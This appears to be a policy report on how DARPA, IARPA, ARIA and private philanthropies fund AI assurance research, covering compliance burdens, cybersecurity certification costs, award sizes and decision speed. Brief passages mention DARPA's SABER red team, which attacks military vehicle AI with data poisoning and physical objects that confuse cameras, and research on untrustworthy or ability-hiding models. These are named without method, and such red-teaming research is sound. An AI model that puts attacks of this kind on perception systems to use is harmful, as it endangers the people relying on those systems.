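Research security rules affect people more than organizations. For an OT, DARPA requires each senior researcher to submit a form on their career, a form on their other funding, and an ORCID number, which is a permanent identifier for researchers. Reviewers look for connections to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, such as funding, appointments or patents filed there. They don't assess national origin, so a Chinese-born researcher with no such ties should pass. DARPA can't fund anyone who takes part in what US law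 calls a "malign foreign talent recruitment program," or an institution that has no policy on these programs.

The obligation continues after signature. A performer that discovers a problem has five business days to report it, and the government then has 30 business days to review the report. Replacing a senior researcher requires new forms and a new assessment.

A team doing fundamental research is free to publish its papers, but it still needs DARPA's approval for press releases and other publicity. That could surprise a nonprofit that normally announces its findings as soon as they are ready.

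The last column of the requirements table covers fundamental research under any kind of award and takes precedence over the other two columns. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that isn't secret but still needs protection, such as technical details of a drone's sensors.

| Requirement | Procurement contract | OT | Fundamental research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM registration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
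| Accounting review | If the contract reimburses costs | No | Only under a cost-reimbursement contract |
| Security controls for CUI | If the work involves CUI | If the work involves CUI | No |
| Disclosure forms for senior researchers | Not normally | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to publish papers | Yes | Yes | No |

DARPA's instructions to applicants give no typical time or cost for the accounting review, security screening or publication approval. This makes them hard for a newcomer to budget for, though a large contractor knows from experience how long they take.

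### Cybersecurity and the suspended certification scheme

Cybersecurity can be the most expensive requirement. Anyone who handles CUI for DARPA must keep it on computer systems that meet a federal standard, usually NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements covering areas such as encryption, account access and records of who used the system. An OT doesn't remove this obligation, because DARPA applies it to everyone it does business with.

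For years, the Defense Department mostly relied on companies to report their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In November 2025 it began phasing in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In the first phase, companies assess themselves and report the result. The second phase was due to begin on November 10, 2026, and would have required many companies that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) to pay an outside assessor.

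The War Department suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification requirements on July 13, 2026. Its chief information officer blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said there were too few assessors to complete the work by November, according to an official article, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026). *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, says that during the suspension officials can't require outside certification in new contracts and must remove it from existing ones. Companies must still assess themselves and meet the underlying standard.

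Suspending the outside assessment may therefore save a small firm only about a third of its compliance costs. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that these costs can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures describe similar firms, the suspension saves about $205,000. The SBA lobbies on behalf of small businesses and its figures are for what costs "can reach," so a research group with a few laptops may well pay less, especially if it keeps CUI on one or two isolated machines.

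Self-assessment also has legal risks. A company that reports a better score than it deserves may face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns that this risk may even have increased, because the government now depends on self-assessments. A five-person group with no security specialist would be wise to pay for advice before reporting a score.

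A task force is now reviewing the whole scheme. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the department asked companies which security controls reduce risk the most and which cost the most for the least improvement. *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. A team planning a bid for 2027 should check the rules again before it buys new systems.

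### ARIA's eligibility rules

ARIA accepts applications from individuals, companies, universities and nonprofits, and it doesn't require an equivalent of SAM registration or the American accounting review. Its main restriction is that applicants must normally do most of the project in the UK, measured by both costs and staff time.

ARIA can make an exception if funding work abroad would increase a programme's benefit to the UK. The applicant must explain what it would contribute, for instance by opening a British office or working with a British university, and ARIA can write those commitments into the agreement. ARIA funds organizations abroad, including the University of Pisa, Galois and the American branch of Topos in Safeguarded AI.

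The canceled competition for Safeguarded AI's machine-learning team had far stricter conditions. ARIA wanted a new British nonprofit, so an existing university or company couldn't have taken the award in its own name. ARIA's questions about the board, security and finances made sense because the team might develop dangerous AI capabilities, and ARIA needed to know who could stop the work. But answering them required applicants to design an institution as well as a research project. Applicants also needed £3.6 million from other funders, 20% of ARIA's £18 million, which favored people with wealthy contacts.

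### A five-person nonprofit

Suppose an American nonprofit has five employees, three of them senior researchers, and spends $1 million a year. It has a method for verifying AI models but has never worked for a government.

For a DARPA OT on fundamental research, such as a CLARA award, it would have eight jobs to do before signing:

1. Register in SAM.
2. Open an electronic invoicing account.
3. Complete DARPA's certifications.
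4. Disclose any conflicts of interest.
5. List any software or data it will deliver with restrictions.
6. Prepare a budget and a schedule of milestones.
7. Submit six disclosure forms, two for each senior researcher.
8. Adopt a written process for handling foreign ties and conflicts.

None of these needs much money, and a competent operations manager could do most of them while the researchers write the proposal. The nonprofit may also want a lawyer to read the model agreement. In one such model, *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, DARPA asks applicants to explain every change they suggest that isn't purely administrative.

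A DARPA procurement contract that reimbursed costs and involved CUI would also require eight jobs. The first five would be the same, and the sixth would be a budget with evidence for each cost. The last two would be passing the accounting review and meeting the cybersecurity standard, but the nonprofit would no longer need the disclosure forms or the process for foreign ties. At the SBA's figure of $388,600, cybersecurity would take 39% of the nonprofit's annual budget. The contract might repay part of this as overhead, but the nonprofit would have to spend the money first.

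| Route | Jobs before signing | Hardest part |
|---|---:|---|
| DARPA OT, fundamental research | 8 | Paperwork on staff and foreign ties |
| DARPA cost-reimbursement contract with CUI | 8 | Cybersecurity, up to about $388,600 |
| IARPA cost-reimbursement contract | about 7 | Accounting review |
| ARIA grant | 4 | Doing most of the work in the UK |

The IARPA figure is for an unclassified project without CUI, under a contract that IARPA signs itself. For ARIA, the nonprofit would supply documents for the agency's financial and security checks, prepare a monthly cost breakdown, agree on milestones and explain how the project would benefit the UK. A nonprofit already based in London could skip the explanation of UK benefit.

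It would also need about $250,000 in savings to cover its first three months of costs, unless it can negotiate an early payment from ARIA or an early milestone under an OT.

### Fiscal sponsors and subcontracts

A group can avoid some of this work by using a fiscal sponsor, a registered organization, usually a charity, that receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. The sponsor signs the agreement, employs or pays the staff, and keeps the accounts. If it already has a SAM registration and an approved accounting system, the researchers don't need their own.

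Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10% of the money they handle, and some charge more for government awards because these take more administration. An 8% fee on the $1.94 million that a CLARA team could receive, excluding hackathon prizes, would be about $155,000. A nonprofit that already has its own legal entity should probably apply for an OT directly, since that fee is expensive if it only replaces a few weeks of paperwork. A sponsor is better value for a group that would otherwise have to incorporate, hire a bookkeeper and pass an accounting review. ARIA can also fund individuals, so a lone researcher applying there may not need a sponsor.

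A sponsor can't take over every compliance task. The senior researchers still have to disclose their funding, and any computer that holds CUI still has to meet the standard. Sponsorship could also create a conflict of interest. DARPA applies its conflict-of-interest rules to legal entities, so the researchers might need a waiver if another project under the same sponsor advises a DARPA office, even if they have never met the people on that project.

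A subcontract moves more of the burden to the prime contractor, perhaps a university, which signs with the agency, sends the invoices and deals with the government's auditors. The prime contractor can also keep the CUI on its own systems. The nonprofit could develop its verification method on public models, for example, and the university could then run it on military data. DARPA allows one team member's work to count as fundamental research even if the rest of the project doesn't, so the nonprofit might be free to publish.

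The subcontractor still has to disclose conflicts of interest and supply a cost proposal as detailed as the prime contractor's. DARPA lets it send confidential figures directly to the government, so it doesn't have to show its salaries to a partner that may later become a competitor. The subcontractor also usually has to wait for the prime contractor to pay it.

The prime contractor normally charges for managing a subaward. Under federal grant rules, a university can add overhead only to the first $50,000 of each subaward, so a 50% overhead rate would add $25,000, or 5%, to the cost of a $500,000 subaward. Companies calculate their charges differently, so the nonprofit should ask what the prime contractor will charge before it joins a team.

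A subcontract can also solve the location problem for an American nonprofit that wants ARIA funding. If a British university leads the project and does more than half of the work, the project meets ARIA's normal rule and doesn't need an exception. But the nonprofit then gets less than half of the budget, and the university negotiates the milestones that the nonprofit's funding depends on.

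## Which organizations do the work

Public records usually list the organization that signs with the agency but not its subcontractors. They still show that DARPA gives AI assurance awards to both large defense companies and small specialist firms, and that ARIA funds a very different group.

### Known winners on AIQ and SABER

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that two prime defense contractors, Lockheed Martin and BAE, have contracts on SABER, the program that attacks the AI in military vehicles and drones. Lockheed Martin is doing its work at its Advanced Technology Laboratories, a research arm in New Jersey, and BAE is doing its work at its electronics business in New Hampshire. Kitware, an employee-owned software company in New York State, announced in May that it had received a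 third contract, for $4 million over two years (Kitware, 2026). Its team includes Scientific Systems Company (SSCI), which specializes in autonomous systems.

Kitware also works on AIQ, the program on predicting how AI models will perform. Its AIQ contract is worth up to $3,715,656 over three years, according to *HR001125CE017* on HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract data. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, also has an AIQ contract, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025).

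| Type | AIQ | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Defense prime or its research arm | – | Lockheed Martin, $4,699,075; BAE Systems, $3,888,370 |
| Specialist research firm | Kitware, $3,715,656 | Kitware, about $4 million; SSCI, on Kitware's team |
| Nonprofit research institute | SRI International | – |

The two primes hold about 68% of the $12.6 million in these SABER contracts, but being a prime doesn't guarantee a larger award, since Kitware's contract is slightly larger than BAE's.

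The table almost certainly undercounts universities. For AIQ, DARPA offered cooperative agreements, which suit universities but don't appear among procurement contracts. A university working for one of the companies would also be missing. The table also leaves out DARPA's older programs on the safety of learning systems (Assured Autonomy) and defenses against deceptive inputs (GARD), as well as IARPA's TrojAI. The pattern could be different in those programs.

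The records also give actual award dates, which are better evidence of speed than the planned dates in the announcements. SRI's award is dated May 15, 2025, 275 days after AIQ's proposal deadline and 120 days after the start date DARPA told applicants to put in their budgets. DARPA dated BAE's SABER award February 1, 2026, 271 days after that program's deadline. The government shutdown of late 2025 could account for 43 of those days, leaving 228. ARIA's medians for two Safeguarded AI calls were 108 and 123 days.

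Company announcements are much less useful for dating awards. Kitware won its AIQ contract in May 2025 and wrote about it that December.

### Who does what on a team

Kitware is the lead performer on its SABER contract, so it answers to DARPA for the whole team. It builds software, takes part in field tests, and develops physical-world attacks, such as objects that confuse a vehicle's cameras. SSCI supplies experience with autonomous systems. As a subcontractor, it would deal mostly with Kitware rather than the government.

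A lead on SABER doesn't have to cover every kind of attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that a team that knew only offensive cyber techniques, and had no one who could build physical objects, would "definitely be competitive," because DARPA would combine the performers it selected into one red team. DARPA therefore does some of the team-building that an integrator would otherwise do, which helps small firms with one unusual skill.

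An independent tester checks what other performers produce. Kitware has this job on AIQ. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a contract to develop an evaluation framework and test AI with it. The work fits AIQ's second Technical Area, so Kitware shouldn't be evaluating its own theory. But Kitware is independent only of the other performers, because DARPA pays it and chooses the questions.

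Agency support contractors work alongside DARPA's own staff and normally do none of the research. They are hard to identify from outside the agency, but HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026), the record of BAE's contract, contains evidence of one. The record was created from a DARPA email address with the tag "ctr," which the Defense Department uses for contractors.

### How money and terms pass down

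The records don't confirm that a university is doing the technical work under a prime contractor on SABER, although the program would suit that arrangement. BAE's contract was already 19% complete, but its record lists no subcontracts. BAE may be doing all the work itself, or its subcontract reports may be late.

BAE is under little pressure to share this contract with small businesses. The Defense Department has an overall goal of placing 30% of subcontracted money with them, but BAE has a comprehensive subcontracting plan, which sets goals for a company or division instead of for each contract, so BAE can meet its goals on other work.

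Suppose a prime does hire a university to design attacks on a drone's vision system, and the research itself costs $100,000. The university's overhead rate is 50%, the prime charges 5% to manage the subcontract, and its fee is 9%, within the range DARPA declared reasonable for SABER:

| Layer | Amount added | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| University's research costs | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| University overhead | $50,000 | $150,000 |
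| Prime's management charge | $7,500 | $157,500 |
| Prime's fee | $14,175 | $171,675 |

DARPA would pay $171,675 for research that would cost it $150,000 under a direct agreement with the university, about 14% more. Research costs would make up 58% of the total, compared with 67% without the prime contractor. The university's overhead is more than twice what the prime adds, so cutting out the prime would save less than critics of large contractors might expect.

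In return for the extra 14%, the prime takes on most of the compliance work. A university that can't do that work itself might otherwise get no DARPA money.

BAE's contract reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee. If DARPA used its standard range of 8.6% to 9.6%, the fee makes up about $308,000 to $341,000 of the contract's value. The fee normally stays the same if the work costs more than planned, so BAE has no profit incentive to let costs grow, but it has less incentive to keep them down than it would under an OT with fixed milestone payments.

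Restrictions travel down the same chain, so SABER's limits on publication would normally bind the university as well as the prime.

Winning doesn't guarantee the team its full budget. When HigherGov (2026) compiled its records, DARPA had committed 42% of the value of BAE's contract and 48% of Lockheed Martin's. The government normally adds the rest as the work proceeds. A large company can plan around that, but a university that hires a researcher for two years is relying partly on money DARPA hasn't yet committed.

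### Why these organizations win

SABER's security conditions ruled out most newcomers, but the agency still had many bids to choose from. HigherGov lists 51 bids for SABER, compared with 13 for AIQ, whose conditions were much looser.

The two counts may not be comparable, because AIQ's required abstracts may have eliminated some teams before they could bid, and either count might cover only part of a program. Still, compliance seems to affect who can bid more than who wins. If most of SABER's 51 bidders met its security conditions, those conditions can't explain why DARPA chose Lockheed Martin, BAE and Kitware over the others.

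DARPA chose the test systems itself, so companies that build military vehicles may have less of an advantage in attacking them than one might expect. One system is a ground vehicle from RACER, a DARPA program on off-road autonomy, with color cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers). The other is a drone with color and thermal cameras. DARPA also planned to vary how much information teams received about each system, to see how much an attacker's access matters.

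Kitware, which sells software and services rather than military vehicles, won a contract about as large as BAE's, so bidders don't need to own a platform to win. Experience with military hardware may still have strengthened the primes' proposals.

Kitware won awards on both AIQ and SABER, which might suggest that DARPA returns to firms it knows. The AIQ contract can't have helped Kitware much with SABER, because DARPA awarded it in May 2025, the same month SABER proposals were due, so Kitware had no AIQ results to show. Older contracts could have helped, as could experience writing successful proposals. Separating DARPA's familiarity with a firm from the firm's ability would require the scores of losing proposals, like those used in the Air Force study of small-business awards.

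Research topic is the explanation that best fits the known awards. AIQ needs mathematics and careful measurement, and its known winners are a research institute and an evaluation company. SABER needs people who can combine attacks on cameras, software and radio links and then try them outdoors, which is closer to the usual work of Lockheed Martin and BAE. But SABER also has security rules, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of the topic. A program on field attacks that required no clearances would be a better test, since it would show whether the prime contractors still won.

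Slow awards probably favor large organizations too. The five-person nonprofit in the previous section spends $1 million a year, so it would spend about $742,000 in the 271 days between SABER's deadline and BAE's award. It would need other income to cover that, without knowing whether DARPA would choose it. Lockheed Martin can put its engineers on another contract while it waits. A faster process might therefore change who applies, even if the eligibility rules stayed the same.

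### The case for and against large contractors

The main argument for large contractors is more realistic testing, which is also DARPA's reason for moving attacks out of the laboratory in SABER. A university team could find a pattern that fools an image classifier on a screen but fails when dust, distance and a second sensor are involved. SABER's red team must consider how its attacks affect several sensors, so experience with complete military systems should help.

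Large contractors may also get their work into military use sooner. SABER concerns systems that the military could deploy within one to three years, and a company that already supplies the armed forces knows which office would buy a testing tool and what the tool would have to connect to. But SABER's contracts only began in February 2026, so it is too early to know whether any military service will adopt the results.

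The same closeness creates a conflict of interest, because a company that sells AI-enabled equipment to the military might prefer tests that its own products pass. DARPA reduces this risk by choosing the vehicles and by combining several organizations into one red team, since one company would find it hard to ignore a weakness that the others can see.

Critics also say that large contractors cost more. HigherGov estimates that BAE's contract supports nine full-time workers and Kitware's AIQ contract supports seven, which works out to about $216,000 per worker per year at BAE and $177,000 at Kitware, a difference of 22%. This is weak evidence because the staffing figures are estimates and the projects differ. Field tests of vehicles cost more than experiments on a computer, and secret work costs more than open work. A fair comparison would need both companies' prices for the same job.

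How openly results are published depends more on the program than on the size of the performer. SABER's restrictions apply to Kitware, which builds its business on open-source software, as well as to Lockheed Martin, while DARPA expected AIQ teams to be free to publish. The complaint about publication is therefore accurate for SABER, but it wrongly blames the performers' size. Some of SABER's secrecy is also justified, since a published attack on a military drone would help an enemy.

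None of the known winners on AIQ or SABER develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. This matters little for SABER, where teams attack the perception and control systems of particular vehicles, but it matters more for AIQ. A theory that works on an open model might fail on a more capable closed one, and an outside team can't inspect the closed model to find out why.

Replacing large contractors with smaller ones wouldn't solve that. No leading AI developer appears among ARIA's recipients for Safeguarded AI either. ARIA's summer 2025 list includes OpenAI, but only for £30,778 of ChatGPT licences.

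### Who ARIA pays for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's lists of signed agreements make a rough count possible. From July 2024 to September 2025 and from January to June 2026, they contain 51 Safeguarded AI agreements above £25,000, worth £29.8 million when ARIA signed them. This leaves out a duplicate entry and a one-month letter of intent. The last two columns include later amendments to the same agreements:

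| Type of recipient | Agreements | Original value | Share | Value after amendments | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies | 12 | £14.7 million | 49% | £22.1 million | 55% |
| Universities | 25 | £9.6 million | 32% | £10.5 million | 26% |
| Nonprofits and research institutes | 12 | £5.4 million | 18% | £7.6 million | 19% |
| Individuals | 2 | £0.1 million | less than 1% | £0.1 million | less than 1% |

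Companies have most of the money, although universities have about half of the agreements. The average university agreement was originally worth about £383,000 and the average company agreement about £1.2 million. ARIA began including VAT in its figures in late 2024, which inflates the reported value of some company contracts. Even if every company figure since then includes VAT, removing it would leave the companies' original total at about £12.3 million, still well above the universities' total.

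The companies are mostly small, and none is a defense prime. BAE has no agreement in ARIA's lists for Safeguarded AI, although its American business won a place on SABER. Its parent company is British and could easily apply to ARIA, so eligibility can't explain the absence. BAE may not have applied, or it may have had little to offer a programme that began with abstract mathematics. The 2026 cybersecurity competition is closer to BAE's usual work, so the winners of that call will be a better test.

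The money is also concentrated, so counting recipients makes it look more evenly spread than it is. HASH, the startup whose supply-chain contract ARIA enlarged in April 2026, now has two agreements together worth about £9.5 million. That is nearly as much as the original value of all 25 university agreements, and about 24% of the total after amendments.

#### The theorists

The most varied group is in TA1.1, the theory part of the programme. ARIA names 22 projects there, and universities lead 16 of them. The others belong to two independent researchers, two small companies, the Topos institute and the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a nonprofit. Their subjects range from the logic of probabilistic programs to ways of proving that a neural network stays within set limits.

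ARIA expected these teams to jointly write a dissertation-length definition of the programme's mathematical languages. It funded people separately and then asked them to combine their work, much as DARPA does with SABER's red team. A large integrator could have hired the same theorists as subcontractors, but it would have added its own charges and might have preferred people it already knew. Because ARIA did the coordination itself, it could give a £51,560 grant to a researcher with no institution.

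That approach gives the programme's own staff more work. Twenty-two teams have to agree on definitions, and none of them can settle a dispute by withholding payment, as a prime contractor could. The approach probably suits theory better than a product with a fixed delivery date.

ARIA's grant lists, like American contract records, can omit the organizations that do the work. ARIA's lists show no grant to ALTER, but the one for summer 2024 includes £345,117 for Ashgro, an American fiscal sponsor. Comparing the grants with the named projects suggests that this money was for ALTER's research. At the usual fee of 5% to 10%, Ashgro would keep between £17,000 and £35,000. Another project has leaders connected with Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde, but only Strathclyde appears in the list.

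#### AI safety nonprofits

Groups that work mainly on the risks and governance of AI hold seven of the programme's agreements, counting Ashgro's. These were originally worth about £2.0 million, or 7% of the total. The largest, which ARIA recorded in the spring of 2025, gave £849,988 to the AI & Democracy Foundation. Others went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the Institute for Law & AI and the Centre for Future Generations. These three probably work on the programme's social and political questions rather than its mathematics.

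The Centre for Future Generations signed its grant agreement on March 26, 2025, according to a full version of ARIA's list for that quarter. If the grant came from the governance call, the agreement was the first from that call, signed 83 days after the deadline.

ARIA chose one of the seven, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, without a competition. It gave the institute a contract for £85,560 under Safeguarded AI in October 2024. The price and date match a report ARIA had planned to buy on hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips. A direct award makes sense for a single report, since a competition might have cost the applicants more than the contract was worth.

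Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks acquire their abilities during training, has the newest of these agreements. ARIA gave it a six-month grant of £186,017 in February 2026. The grant shows that a technical AI safety group can enter the programme, though it is less than 1% of the money.

These groups do better in a separate set of small awards for the wider research area, Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA planned to spend up to £5 million on these awards, with a limit of £500,000 each. The same lists include 14 of them, worth £4.6 million in total, and nonprofits hold about 42% of the money. Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, has a six-month contract for £499,977. Ashgro has three grants totalling nearly £1.2 million, presumably on behalf of several research groups.

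The difference probably reflects the work more than any preference for one kind of organization. The main programme's largest contracts are for building software over two years or more, and few AI safety nonprofits have enough engineers to do that. An award of a few hundred thousand pounds for an open-ended question suits these nonprofits much better. ARIA could bring more nonprofits into the main programme by dividing the large contracts, but it would then have more pieces of software to integrate.

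### Galois

Galois, an American software verification company, helps test these explanations because DARPA has long funded it and ARIA chose it too. Many things that make a company a convenient DARPA contractor, such as an approved accounting system, don't help an ARIA application. Galois also didn't need access to British military equipment, and its American location was a disadvantage.

ARIA awarded Galois a £177,006 contract in July 2025 after an open competition, as one of its small awards for Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA most likely chose Galois because it is one of the few organizations that can prove a realistic piece of software has no exploitable faults, a skill that a programme about mathematical guarantees needs.

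ARIA added £3,207,125 and 26 months to the contract in June 2026. The original contract paid about £22,000 a month, and the addition pays about £123,000 a month, more than five times as much. The contract should now run until about May 2028, six months after the latest end date for the cybersecurity projects. ARIA's entry includes neither a programme name nor a description of the new work.

The enlargement is weaker evidence of Galois's skill than the first contract, because ARIA held no new open competition for it. By then ARIA had worked with Galois for ten months, so familiarity could have mattered as well as ability. ARIA had also turned Safeguarded AI toward cybersecurity, which made Galois's experience in software verification more valuable.

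The case also doesn't show that compliance is unimportant at DARPA. Galois evidently has both the skill to do the work and the ability to manage government contracts, so its DARPA record can't show how much each helped it win awards. ARIA's first contract helps distinguish the two, at least for one company. It suggests that some experienced DARPA performers would still win awards without the paperwork, although they would face competitors that DARPA's rules now keep out.

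## Philanthropic grants and how their speed compares

Some groups that ARIA funds also raise money from philanthropists. In 2025, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to Topos, Timaeus and the AI & Democracy Foundation. Private funders don't have to follow procurement law or hold public competitions, so how quickly they make grants gives some idea of how much time a government agency could save without those duties.

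Private funders usually report the time to a decision, whereas DARPA and ARIA measure time to award up to when both sides sign. A private funder's decision is closer to a selection letter than to a signed award, and legal checks may still follow it.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directs much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's giving. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research. It covered 21 areas, many of them forms of AI assurance, such as testing whether a model can hide dangerous abilities. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

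Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to send a research plan, a timeline and a budget, preferably within six weeks. These documents and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant. Larger grants needed more discussion, and new organizations faced extra checks and a higher standard. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and paid only after legal checks.

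Those targets add up to about 75 days, excluding the time applicants spent writing. The equivalent for DARPA's accelerated awards is 88 days, which includes signing the agreement. On paper, DARPA's quickest route for awards of up to $2 million is about as fast as a large private funder's open call.

Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published how long its decisions took. The call closed on April 15, 2025, but the form stayed open for another three months. Open Philanthropy warned that it expected to answer late applicants more slowly because most of the staff had moved on to reviewing full proposals.

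The call also limited overhead to 10% of a project's direct costs. A university that normally charges 50% would have to make an exception or ask its fundraising office to accept the money as a gift. Either could take time, although Open Philanthropy offered to help with the gift option.

Coefficient Giving has since tried to speed up. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reports that it has shortened its investigations and is making faster decisions and bigger grants. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

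The largest grant for AI safety is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the group needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the nonprofit was founded in June 2026 and the grant was announced in the second week of July. The announcement came at most about 40 days after the founding, but talks could have begun long before the nonprofit existed.

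ARIA's canceled competition for a new machine-learning nonprofit was open to everyone. Coefficient Giving instead chose one team and is its only funder for now. That saved other teams from writing long proposals for nothing, but gave them no chance to compete for the money.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn pays for. It has a slow route and a fast one, and applicants use the same form for both.

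The slow route is a funding round. Evaluators called Recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. The donor decides how much weight to give each Recommender, and software turns these judgments into proposed grants. For its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of April 22, expected to announce recommendations in September and planned to pay by the end of the year. On that schedule, an organization that applied on the deadline would wait 132 to 161 days for a result and up to 253 days for the money.

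The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fast route is a "speculation grant." According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025), about 40 people, called speculators, each have a budget, typically $400,000, and can approve grants alone. Approval can come within a week of the request, but there is no time limit. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval.

The fund deducts this early money from whatever the round later recommends:

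Later payment = max(0, round's recommendation − speculation grant)

Suppose a speculator gives a nonprofit $50,000 in March. If the round leads to a $200,000 recommendation in September, the nonprofit receives another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the nonprofit receives nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

The speculator's next budget also depends on how the Recommenders value their grants. In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 spends $50,000 on one grant. The Recommenders value that grant at $33,000, relative to the best dollar anyone gave in the round. Tallinn has provided enough money to triple these values, so the speculator gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 to give next time. Someone who repeatedly backs weak projects has less to give. The fund therefore checks quick decisions after paying, whereas a government agency does most of its checking before it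 signs.

Applicants who want the fast route must still submit a full application, because the Recommenders need one. The fund tells them, "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already won a speculation grant through the fast route.

David Dalrymple, who was then directing Safeguarded AI, appears on the 2025 list of speculators. He could act much faster on speculation grants, which he could approve by himself, than on ARIA grants in the same field, which needed a call, outside reviewers and the chief executive's approval.

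The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The median of the 88 recommendations was about $240,000. Of these, 82 followed earlier speculation grants, which had a median of $40,000.

About a quarter of the total, $8.83 million, came as new matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. Timaeus was recommended for $276,000, but $70,000 of that had already been awarded as a speculation grant and the other $206,000 was a matching pledge, so Timaeus got no new money from the round until it found other donors.

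A nonprofit must have charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, and individuals need a sponsor before they apply. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that also appears in ARIA's grant lists, was to receive the money for eight of the 88 recommendations, though it would share the money for one of them with another charity. Recipients must normally release their work as open source, so a startup with a closed-source evaluation tool may prefer an SBIR award.

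### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects. From 2017 until it closed in 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. It also published a measured response time, which is rare among private funders.

Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund at any time. One fund manager usually evaluated the application, and the chair checked the decision. According to the application form, the fund aimed to respond to most applications within three weeks and to all within two months. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written by the outgoing chair in 2023, reports a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days.

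The periods differ, but the higher mean fits the chair's admission that a few applicants waited a very long time. Those long waits matter more than the median to someone deciding whether to turn down a job. A researcher with three months of savings can plan around a reliable 50-day wait more easily than around one that is usually 29 days and occasionally 150.

The chair blamed the delays mainly on staffing. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications to the fund rose from 211 to 878 and grants rose from 34 to 263. Most managers worked on the fund for only 3 to 10 hours a week alongside other jobs, and its parent organization, EA Funds, had one full-time employee. Accepting applications all year had given the fund access to projects that other funders missed, but it also replaced a few busy periods with hundreds of separate deadlines.

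Another delay came when EA Funds stopped processing grants from June 1 to July 31 while it merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit. EA Funds had warned that it would not process requests submitted after May 9 until at least August 1, so someone who applied on May 10 would wait at least 83 days for processing to begin. According to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, the LTFF gave priority to registered charities after the pause and told individuals to expect a longer wait. Individuals had been some of its main recipients.

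*Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons for closing the fund. Its managers had other work they considered more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and groups working near politics also took disproportionate time and created legal risks for the parent charity. The old managers were to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons.

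The rest went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. EA Funds expects most of the new fund's grants to be below $150,000 and very few to exceed $300,000. It has declined to promise a response time until it can meet one, and warned that the first few months would be slow. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for about ten grants of $100,000, so its speed may soon depend as much on fundraising as on staff.

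### Manifund's regranting

Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, uses regranting, in which individuals receive a budget and choose the grants. A researcher can post a proposal on the site, or a regrantor can find a project and suggest that its team apply. The regrantor then commits the money, often with a public note explaining why, and Manifund handles the payment. Manifund points out that regranting needs less overhead than a committee.

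Manifund (2025) claims that "when needed" it can get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor submits a recommendation. That week starts after someone has chosen the project, so it excludes the time researchers spend seeking a regrantor's attention, which some never get. ARIA's six-week target for signing agreements starts at a similar point.

Manifund publishes the month and amount of every regrant but not the waiting times. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, worth about $2 million. The median grant was about $6,500, and some paid only for a trip to a conference. The largest was $200,000 for Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, from a regrantor who had asked the group to apply. Four others added $165,000, so Forethought received $365,000 through five separate decisions without a committee meeting.

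The program also needs new donors each year. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund asked for at least $2 million to repeat the previous year's program and ideally $5 million to expand it. It also invited employees of AI companies to become regrantors with their own money.

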